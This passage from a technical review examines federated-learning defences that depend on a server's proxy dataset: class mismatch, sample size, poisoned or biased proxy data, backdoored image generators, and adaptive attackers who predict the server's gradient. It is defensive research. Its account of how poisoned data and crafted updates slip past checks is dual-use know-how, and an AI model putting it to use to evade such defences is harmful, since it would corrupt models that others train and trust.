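If the server's dataset lacks a class, the server's update can oppose those of honest clients that hold that class. For example, the last layer of a ten-class classifier has ten biases, numbers that set its general tendency to choose each class. If the model starts by giving every class a probability of 10%, a client with only frogs will raise the frog bias by 0.9 units and lower the other nine by 0.1 each. A server with equal numbers of everything except frogs will lower the frog bias by 0.1 and raise the others by about 0.011 each. These two bias updates point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1.

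Ten biases are a tiny part of a network, and the client's and server's data may train most of the rest in similar ways, such as the parts that detect edges and textures. If the server's data had half the proper share of frogs, it would also push the frog bias down, half as strongly, but its frog images would help the other layers learn what frogs look like. Without any frog images, the server's data would do nothing to offset the push.

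The most direct test of missing classes comes from *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026), which introduces a defence called BR-DRAG. It keeps every client but bends each update towards the server's own update $g_0$:

$$(1-\lambda_k)\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k+\lambda_k\, g_0,\qquad \lambda_k=\tfrac12(1-c_k)$$

where $c_k$ is again the cosine between the two. An update at right angles to the server's becomes an even blend of both, and a directly opposed one becomes the server's update. The method therefore relies on the server's data more than FLTrust does, since any error in $g_0$ goes straight into the global model.

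With 30% of clients malicious, removing three classes from the server's data lowered BR-DRAG's accuracy, but it stayed above FLTrust's accuracy with a complete dataset. The size of the drop is hard to judge because the paper shows the results only as curves and gives the dataset as CIFAR-100 in the text but CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption. Removing three classes leaves an overlap of 0.97 for CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for CIFAR-10. The comparison with FLTrust is also weak evidence about the effect of mismatch, because the server held about 3,000 examples, enough for its own update to be useful training.

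Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) went further in *Defending the Edge*, using a proxy dataset that shared no classes with the clients' data. Their defence, FeRA, runs 64 images through each client's model and records the activations (the outputs of the network's internal units) in the layer just before the final classification. It subtracts the global model's activations on the same images and measures how widely the differences vary. Honest clients learn from varied data, so their models shift in more varied ways than backdoored models do. On CIFAR-10, the variance along each of the five main directions was on average 68% lower for malicious clients. FeRA combines this measure with checks on the clients' parameters, such as whether several models are suspiciously alike, and shrinks the updates it flags.

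When the server used CIFAR-100 images instead of CIFAR-10 images to protect a CIFAR-10 model, the attack success rate rose from 1.35% to 3.64% and main-task accuracy fell from 87.26% to 84.47%. These losses are modest given that the two datasets share no classes. But both contain small photographs of the same general kind, so the test changed the classes and left the style of the images much the same. FeRA also assumes that most clients are honest, because it identifies suspects by comparing them with the other clients.

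### How many examples are enough

Even defences that use matching data need different numbers of examples. MASA raises each model's error on proxy images and measures how fast it climbs. In its main tests, the server had 500 images. Xu and colleagues then tested it with fewer, and the table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

| Proxy images | 500 | 250 | 200 | 125 | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
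| Identically distributed clients | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Non-IID clients (α = 0.5) | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 60.4% | 100.0% |

When the clients' data was identically distributed, MASA did almost as well with 50 images as with 500. When the data was non-IID, it began to weaken at 125 images and had failed completely by 50. Main-task accuracy did not reveal the failure, because it stayed between 86% and 89% throughout.

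The likely reason is that honest models trained on similar data produce similar test results, so a backdoored model stands out even when the measurement is noisy. If the honest models differ from one another, the gap between them and the backdoored model is narrower, and noise from a small dataset can hide it. The number of examples a server needs therefore probably depends on how different its clients are, as well as on how many classes the task has.

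The number of classes matters because random sampling itself changes the label mix. A random sample of 100 from ten balanced classes has an average overlap of about 0.88 with the data it came from, which is harmless according to the results in the FLTrust table. A random sample of 100 from 100 balanced classes misses about 37 classes entirely, and its overlap is only about 0.63. With 1,000 examples, the overlap rises to about 0.87. Choosing the same number of examples from each class avoids the problem if the clients' mix is also balanced.

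Beyond a certain size, extra examples help some defences but not others. Shestakov and colleagues found that Grad-BANT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 83.8% and 84.4% as the server's dataset grew from 100 to 2,000 images. Strong augmentation, which randomly distorts the images, had a larger effect. BR-DRAG, however, lost accuracy as its dataset shrank from 6,000 images to 2,000. Grad-BANT uses the server's gradient only to weight the clients, whereas BR-DRAG blends the server's update into the global model. BR-DRAG's proxy dataset therefore also serves as training data, and more training data usually helps.

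### Why defences need different things

A defence that takes a gradient direction from the proxy data needs that gradient to be roughly right overall, so the data must contain the right classes in about the right proportions, and the examples must look like the clients'. A few examples can be enough, because even a rough direction can distinguish an honest update from a reversed one.

A loss test can't detect damage to a class that is missing from the server's data, so if the server has no frog images, an attacker who ruins only the frog class will pass. Class proportions in the server's data matter less if the server measures the loss for each class separately, as in FedVal.

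MASA needs shared classes and correct labels. FeRA and SD-CSFL don't use labels and only need images that make honest and malicious models behave differently. BackdoorIndicator and Coward can work without shared classes, because the server trains the model on its own images.

The next table sets out which kinds of mismatch the tests of four defences covered.

| Defence | Missing classes | Skewed proportions | Different appearance | Examples |
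|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Fails with only one class present | Works at an overlap of 0.7, often fails at 0.5 | Not tested | About 100 for up to ten classes |
| MASA | Not tested | Not tested | Generated images, probably modelled on the clients' dataset | About 200 with non-IID clients |
| FeRA | Works with no shared classes | Not tested | Not tested | 64 |
| SD-CSFL | Not tested | Not tested | Slightly worse with generated images | 14,523 used for ten classes |

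The biggest gap in the evidence is about how closely the server's images must resemble the clients' in appearance. Mai and colleagues used rendered letters and STL-10 photographs, but both datasets were also small and one lacked a class. They did not run the same defence with a matching server dataset, so we can't tell from their results how much each difference weakened the defence.

### Estimating overlap without seeing the clients' data

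To judge whether its dataset is good enough, a server needs an estimate of the clients' class mix. Each client could send the share of each class in its data, and secure aggregation could add these up, with random noise for differential privacy. With ten classes and a fairly strict privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 1$), a standard method adds noise with an average size of 2 to each class total. With 1,000 clients, the resulting error in the estimate of $T$ averages at most about 0.01. With 20 hospitals, the error could be about 0.5, which makes the estimate useless. The method therefore suits a phone app but not a small medical network, unless the hospitals are willing to disclose their counts.

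If a fifth of all clients are malicious and lie about their data, they can also make a server dataset with 60% of its examples in one class appear to have an overlap of 0.68 when the true figure is 0.5. FLTrust's results suggest that a dataset with an overlap of about 0.68 works, while one with about 0.5 often fails.

Class counts don't reveal a domain gap. For that, the clients could send class statistics like those that Hoefler and colleagues collect. These would give the server the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features, the numbers that a public network computes from an image. The server could do the same with its own images and calculate the Fréchet distance between the two:

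$$\|\mu_c-\tilde\mu_c\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_c+\tilde\Sigma_c-2(\Sigma_c\tilde\Sigma_c)^{1/2}\right)$$

where the tildes mark the server's values. A distance of zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The difficulty is in interpreting anything else. Nobody has worked out what distance makes FLTrust or MASA fail, and a difference that the public network finds large, such as colour, may hardly affect the clients' model.

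The server can check the overlap more easily by running the global model on the proxy dataset. If the model correctly classifies 90% of the server's car and ship images but 20% of its truck images, the truck images may not resemble the clients', or the clients may have few truck images. An attack on the truck class would produce the same result. The check also doesn't cover classes that are missing from the server's data.

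The reverse check, in which the server trains a model on its own data and asks clients how well it does on theirs, can also mislead. The datasets that Mai and colleagues used would have scored very poorly on it, although they helped training succeed when most clients were malicious.

The most relevant quantity is probably the gap between the server's gradient and the clients', because both the FLTrust example and the Grad-BANT theorem depend on it. A server could measure this gap using a few clients it has reason to trust, such as hospitals run by its own organisation. It would divide the length of the difference between its own gradient and the trusted clients' average gradient by the length of that average. A ratio well below 1 is reassuring, but a ratio above 1 means the server's gradient could point in any direction. The ratio tends to rise as training converges, so the server would have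 to keep measuring it.

*Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* reports a related measurement from a full training run on CIFAR-100. The honest clients' average cosine similarity with the server's update, weighted by the relative lengths of the updates, stayed positive in every round, even when data was split very unevenly among clients (α = 0.1). But the server's data came from the same benchmark as the clients' data, and the experimenters knew which clients were honest.

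All these measures compare the server's data with the clients' pooled data. A client whose data is split evenly between two of ten classes has an overlap of only 0.2 with a perfectly balanced proxy dataset. Giving each group of similar clients its own clean dataset, as Rassou and Gonzalez do, addresses this problem, which a closer match to the pooled data would not solve.

### An experiment that would separate the mismatches

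To find out how much each kind of mismatch matters, an experiment would have to change one at a time and keep the rest fixed. It would need a collection with the same classes in several visual styles. DomainNet, a public set with photographs, paintings and sketches of the same 345 kinds of object, would do. The clients could hold photographs of ten of these classes in equal numbers, and the server would start with 1,000 other photographs, 100 per class, as the matching control. Each of the other server datasets would differ from the control in one respect:

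| What changes | Server's dataset | Overlap in class mix |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 1,000 photographs from seven classes, in equal numbers | 0.7 |
| Proportions | 1,000 photographs, with six classes at 5% each and four at 17.5% | 0.7 |
| Appearance | 100 images per class, with 25%, 50% or all of them sketches | 1.0 |
| Number | 50, 100 or 500 photographs, in equal numbers per class | 1.0 |

The first two rows have the same overlap, but the first is missing some classes, while the second has at least 50 photographs of every class. If the first did worse, the overlap figure alone would be a poor guide, and a server should cover every class before trying to match the proportions. If the two did equally badly, total variation would be enough. A further test could use 10,000 sketches, which should do little better than 1,000 if the gradient argument is right.

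The same datasets should be tested with several defences that use them differently, at least FLTrust, MASA, a loss filter and FeRA, and with both similar and very uneven clients. Each experiment needs a matching dataset as a control, because baselines vary so much between papers. Without one, a poor result could come from either a mismatch or a difference in implementation. In tests by Shestakov and colleagues, for example, FLTrust reached only 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with no attack and fell to chance when 40% of clients sent random noise.

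The choice of task and attack matters just as much. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses*. They found that about 30% tested only on MNIST, which they consider naturally robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. A test of mismatch should include an attacker who knows what the server's dataset lacks and targets those gaps. It should also repeat each condition with different classes missing or favoured, since a lack of truck images may do more harm than a lack of frog images.

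Overall accuracy can look acceptable even when the model fails on a whole class, so the experiment should report accuracy for each class. It should also report the attack success rate and how often the defence rejects honest clients whose main class is missing from the server's data. Recording the gap between the server's gradient and the honest clients' gradients in every round would show whether that gap predicts which runs fail.

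## Whether the proxy data can be trusted

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an attacker has poisoned the server's dataset, which could happen if the examples come from the internet or if an employee is working for the attacker. They say a provider's own staff can make the few examples needed, but that doesn't help a server that downloads its images or generates them with a model that someone else trained.

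### How little contamination is enough

*META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured what happens to five defences when a few poisoned examples get into the small dataset that the defences assume is clean. All five protect a model that one party trains on data from untrusted sources, and none was designed for federated learning.

| Defence | Task | Size of "clean" set | Result when clean | Poisoned examples added | Result afterwards |
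|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | Find poisoned images | 100 | Catches 99.95% | 1 | Catches 3.11% |
| MNTD | Recognise backdoored models | 1,000 | Score of 99.9 (guessing scores 50) | 10 | Score of 62.8 |
| Neural Cleanse | Remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack success 18.8% | 30 | Attack success 62.7% |
| I-BAU | Remove a backdoor | 1,000 | Attack success 12.6% | 8 | Attack success 81.8% |
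| MW-Net | Train despite wrong labels | 100 | Accuracy 91.2% | 20 | Accuracy 81.8% |

Only I-BAU's figure is for less than 1% contamination, although Zeng and colleagues summarise the results as a dramatic loss of performance at that level. MW-Net was still useful with a fifth of its examples mislabelled, since accuracy without any defence was 70.0%. The other four methods were tested with images containing a planted trigger, which did far more damage per example than mislabelling.

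### Wrong labels, planted triggers and bias

These results don't apply directly to FLTrust or MASA, which use their data differently, but we can work out roughly what each kind of contamination would do.

A mislabelled example in the server's dataset can distort the gradient FLTrust uses to judge clients' updates. Late in training, the model fits the clean examples well, so their gradients are small. But FLTrust never trains the global model on the server's examples, so the model doesn't learn the wrong label and that example's gradient stays large. Suppose 99 clean examples have an average gradient of length 0.05, and one mislabelled example has a gradient of length 5 at right angles to it. The two contribute about equally to the server's average, which turns by 45 degrees. If the honest clients' updates are also at right angles to the mislabelled example's gradient, their cosines with the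 server's average all shrink by the same factor and their relative weights stay the same. But an update that follows only the mislabelled example now has a cosine of 0.71 instead of zero. An accidental labelling mistake may therefore do little harm unless an attacker knows about it and uses it.

Triggered images planted in the proxy data can make backdoored models score higher than honest ones. Suppose 5% of the proxy images carry the attacker's trigger and the attacker's label, and every model classifies 90% of the clean images correctly. An honest model then scores 85.5% on the whole set and a backdoored one scores 90.5%, so a server that ranks clients by accuracy would prefer the backdoored model. In MASA, the triggered images would raise the honest models' losses and narrow the gap that the method relies on. SD-CSFL ignores labels, but a backdoored model is very confident about triggered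 images, so they would lower the high entropy that the method uses to detect it.

A dataset can also be biased without any single example being wrong. FLTrust failed with server datasets that were correctly labeled but had too many examples of one class. An attacker who supplies data could create this bias by choosing which genuine examples to offer, and checking the examples one at a time would not reveal it.

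### What people and filters miss

The obvious safeguard is to have people inspect the data. Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 10% of the images in each set, using a different attack for each set. They hired 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies. Three inspectors checked each set, looking at every image with its label and judging whether it was clean.

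| What the attacker changed | Poisoned images the inspectors missed |
|---|---|
| The label only | 8.3% |
| The image and the label | 10.8% |
| The image only | More than 86% |

The inspectors also rejected 9.13% of the clean images. At these rates, if an attacker had changed both the image and the label in 100 of 1,000 examples, an inspector would keep about 818 clean images and 11 poisoned ones, so 1.3% of the approved set would be poisoned. A server drawing 100 images from that set would have about a 73% chance of getting at least one poisoned image. If the attacker had changed only the images, about 9.5% of the approved set would be poisoned, compared with 10% before the inspection.

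The study used CIFAR-10 images, which are only 32 pixels wide, and people might spot more in larger pictures. The study also doesn't undermine the case for having staff make the data themselves. Outsiders then have no chance to alter it, and knowing where an example came from is better protection than looking at it.

Spot checks of a large downloaded or generated set are even weaker. If a server examines 100 random examples and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of the whole set could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% requires checking about 300 examples and finding no flaws, and spot checks only catch flaws that are visible.

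Automatic filters did no better. Zeng and colleagues tested five filters against four attacks, using each to pick 100 clean images from the class under attack. No filter picked more than 94 clean images, and several did worse than picking at random. One filter chose the images closest to a typical member of the class, which it reconstructed from a model trained on the poisoned data. Against one backdoor attack, all 100 images it picked were poisoned, although only a tenth of the class was poisoned. The model had probably learned the trigger as the most typical feature of the class.

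### Sifting out a clean subset

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a clean subset without having any clean data to start from. It relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data does badly on poisoned data. If the model has seen only correctly labelled cats, for example, it will have a high loss on a cat labelled "dog". The method therefore looks for the subset $B$ of the dataset $D$ that makes this loss as high as possible:

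$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L(\theta_B,z),\qquad \theta_B=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

Here $\theta_B$ is the model trained on $B$, and $L$ is its loss on an example $z$. $B$ must contain at least half of the data, with the same number of examples from each class.

Trying every subset is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with several models and with randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of the images. It then averages each example's weights and keeps the examples with the highest averages in each class.

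On CIFAR-10, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift selected included no poisoned ones under any of 12 attacks. It also selected no poisoned images from any of three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. When I-BAU used the selected images as its clean set, attack success on road signs was 10.7%, against 12.6% with a truly clean set and 96.6% with a random sample of the poisoned data. Zeng and colleagues also used full knowledge of Meta-Sift to disguise poisoned images, and it still selected none of them.

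A server could use Meta-Sift on downloaded data, but only if clean examples are the majority in every class. The method reliably identifies clean examples amounting to only about 5% of the dataset. That is enough for most defences, but a server that needs 1,000 clean examples would have to download about 20,000. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the method also favours unusually consistent images, which they see as an advantage. In a federation, however, a proxy dataset of very ordinary trucks could make an honest client with unusual ones look suspicious.

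Later work keeps the idea of starting from a few clean examples but questions parts of the method. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024) points out that separating all the poisoned examples with Meta-Sift requires knowing how many there are or guessing a cut-off. This matters less to a server that needs only a small clean set. *Q-Detection* (2025) still calls Meta-Sift the state of the art but criticises its heavy computation, though in Zeng and colleagues' own tests it took about eight minutes on CIFAR-10, while three of the five older filters took at least an hour and a half.

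*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) picks a few clean examples by how they respond to small perturbations. It then makes a model forget them and relearn the rest, which strengthens any backdoor. Examples that this model misclassifies are probably clean.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, use a similar approach when a developer trains only the last layers of a downloaded model. They found that existing detectors did badly in this setting, even with clean data. They gave two detectors 1,000 clean images to help find the poisoned images in CIFAR-10. One found none. The other found 32% of them under one attack and 23% under another, and after it removed those, the attacks still succeeded 65% and 87% of the time. A clean dataset is therefore not always enough to clean a larger one, so a server may not be able to rely on a hundred images of its own to check thousands of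 downloaded ones.

Filtering can also bias the data. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a filter that wrongly rejects most of the clean examples in the class that the backdoor targets, and adds a step to recover them. Without that step, a server would remove the poison but keep too few examples of that class. *SAGE* (2026) cleans poisoned training data by starting from verified examples, so a server would still need a trustworthy source of those.

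### What a poisoned generator could do

A server that generates its proxy data relies on a generator that an attacker could have corrupted. Zhang and colleagues list three ways an attacker can corrupt a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features. The provider can plant a backdoor, a third party can alter a clean model and upload it to a site such as Hugging Face, or someone can poison the developer's training data. All three apply to image generators too.

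Researchers have built backdoored diffusion models that make normal images until a trigger appears in the prompt or in the starting noise. Such a backdoor would rarely affect proxy data. A server that enters "a photo of a truck" will not set off a backdoor whose trigger is a rare word or an odd character. With a class-conditional GAN such as StyleGAN-XL, the server supplies only a class and random numbers, and it would almost never draw numbers that contain a trigger. SD-CSFL's long prompts, which combine features suggested by ChatGPT, are more likely to include a trigger word by chance.

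Ordinary prompts are not always safe, however. Web images with false captions can teach a generator a wrong association, so that a request for a dog produces something closer to a cat. A dishonest provider could also make a generator put a faint mark on every truck it generates. Someone looking through the images would notice the cats but might well overlook the mark, since the inspectors did badly when only the image had changed.

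Zeng and colleagues cite attacks that succeeded by poisoning only 0.01% of the training data, though these were on models that recognise images, not on generators. In a collection of 400 million images, 0.01% is 40,000 images.

Sifting would be less useful for generated images than for downloaded ones. A poisoned download usually contains both good and bad truck images, but one fault in a generator can affect every truck image it makes. In that case, Meta-Sift would have no clean majority to find. The server could instead train a classifier on one generator's images and test it on images from another developer's generator. If the classifier did much worse on one class than on the rest, someone should inspect that class. This check would miss any fault that both generators had learned from the same web images.

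To exploit a poisoned generator, an attacker would also have to control clients in the federation and guess which generator the server uses. That is a lot of effort for one target, so accidental errors, such as a generated truck that looks like a car, are probably more common. But Xu and colleagues, who used a public StyleGAN-XL checkpoint for MASA, considered only attacks from clients and did not report checking the generator.

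### An attacker who knows the defence

Even perfectly clean data may not stop an attacker who designs updates to pass the server's check. Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust against an attacker who knew every client's update and the server's own update in each round, and who chose malicious updates to push the global model as far as possible in the wrong direction. When the server's data matched the clients' and a fifth of the clients were malicious, FLTrust's test error was 6% on unevenly split MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10.

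These errors, and those on the other four datasets, are the same as under the Trim attack, which was the starting point for the adaptive one, so knowing the defence gave the attacker no measurable advantage. A weak search for better updates probably doesn't explain this, because the same search was very effective against a variant of FLTrust in which Cao and colleagues added the server's own update to the average. That variant would have looked safe in tests with existing attacks alone, none of which raised its error on unevenly split MNIST above 10%, but the adaptive attack raised it to 94%.

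When the server's data were skewed, with 60% of the examples from one class, the Trim attack raised the error on Fashion-MNIST to 21% and the adaptive attack raised it to 90%. A close match between the server's data and the clients' data therefore matters most when the attacker knows the defence.

FLTrust withstood the adaptive attack on every dataset until at least 40% of clients were malicious, and on some until 60% or more were. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also designed their adaptive attack only to ruin accuracy, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could design a backdoor to get past FLTrust. Later tests by others gave mixed results. In those by Shestakov and colleagues, FLTrust collapsed when malicious clients sent random noise. Sending noise requires no knowledge of the defence, so the failure probably has more to do with the implementation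 than with a cleverer attacker.

The defences that use generated data have had less demanding tests:

| Defence | What the attacker knows | Test against an attack designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Everything, including the server's update | Yes, for untargeted attacks |
| MASA | Not which defence the server uses | None reported |
| GAN trained on the global model | The defence, but not honest clients' data | Left to future work |

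Xu and colleagues state that MASA's use remains confidential. Some of their attackers see the average of all clients' updates, but they use it to make their backdoors last longer or blend in, not to pass MASA's test. Xu and colleagues tried only two attacks with generated proxy images, and neither uses this average.

It is hard to rely on keeping a defence's method secret. The code for MASA is public, and an attacker could prepare for several published defences at once. Clients could also learn from what the server sends back. For example, SD-CSFL sends rejected clients either no new model or a distorted one, so an attacker could infer that its last update was rejected. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the method and rely only on the proxy data being secret. Zafar and colleagues assume a knowledgeable attacker, but their proxy data are hard to keep secret because clients can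 train a similar generator.

### Whether an attacker can reproduce the data

A public generator makes the proxy data easier to guess. Anyone can download StyleGAN-XL and generate 50 images of each CIFAR-10 class. With Stable Diffusion, the attacker also has to guess the prompts, but one like "a photo of a truck" is easy to guess. SD-CSFL's randomly combined features would hide the exact prompts, though an attacker could ask ChatGPT for a similar list.

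The attacker would not get exactly the same images without the server's random numbers, but it may not need them. Suppose the server computes its gradient from $m$ generated images and the attacker estimates it from $M$ others from the same generator. If $r$ is the variance of the gradient between single images, divided by the squared length of the average gradient, the cosine between the two results is roughly

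$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+r/m)(1+r/M)}}$$

With $r=500$ and $M=50{,}000$, the cosine is about 0.41 if the server uses 100 images, 0.70 if it uses 500 and 0.95 if it uses 5,000. A larger proxy dataset gives the server a more accurate gradient but also makes that gradient easier to predict.

An attacker who predicts the server's gradient can get a high trust score from FLTrust by sending an update that points the same way, but if the server's data match the clients', that update also improves the model. The attacker can do harm by exploiting differences between the generated images and the clients' images. If the generated trucks are all seen from the side, the attacker can discover this by generating some, then look for updates that fit side views but make the model worse on the clients' photographs. If the server instead used 100 private photographs taken by staff, the attacker would have to guess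 what was unusual about them.

Generating fresh images each round would help against an attacker who had obtained the server's images, through an insider or a leak, and trained its model to do well only on those. Zeno draws new examples after the updates arrive for a similar reason. But new images from the same generator have the same peculiarities, so they would help little against an attacker who had studied the generator. StyleGAN-XL is fast enough to make a new set every round, but a slow diffusion model such as ADM is not.

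Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zafar and colleagues report testing an attacker who reproduces the server's data. For MASA, such a test could compare attackers who have the server's exact images, the same generator with different random numbers, a different generator, or none of these. If the attacker with the exact images succeeded and the one with the same generator failed, fresh images would be worth generating. If both succeeded, the server would need a private source of data.

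That source could be small. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing the server's dataset by level of trust and giving the more trusted parts more influence. A server could give the most weight to a hundred examples made by its own staff and less to thousands of generated ones. An attacker with the same generator would still not know the staff's examples, and the server could also use those examples to look for classes in which the generated images were wrong.
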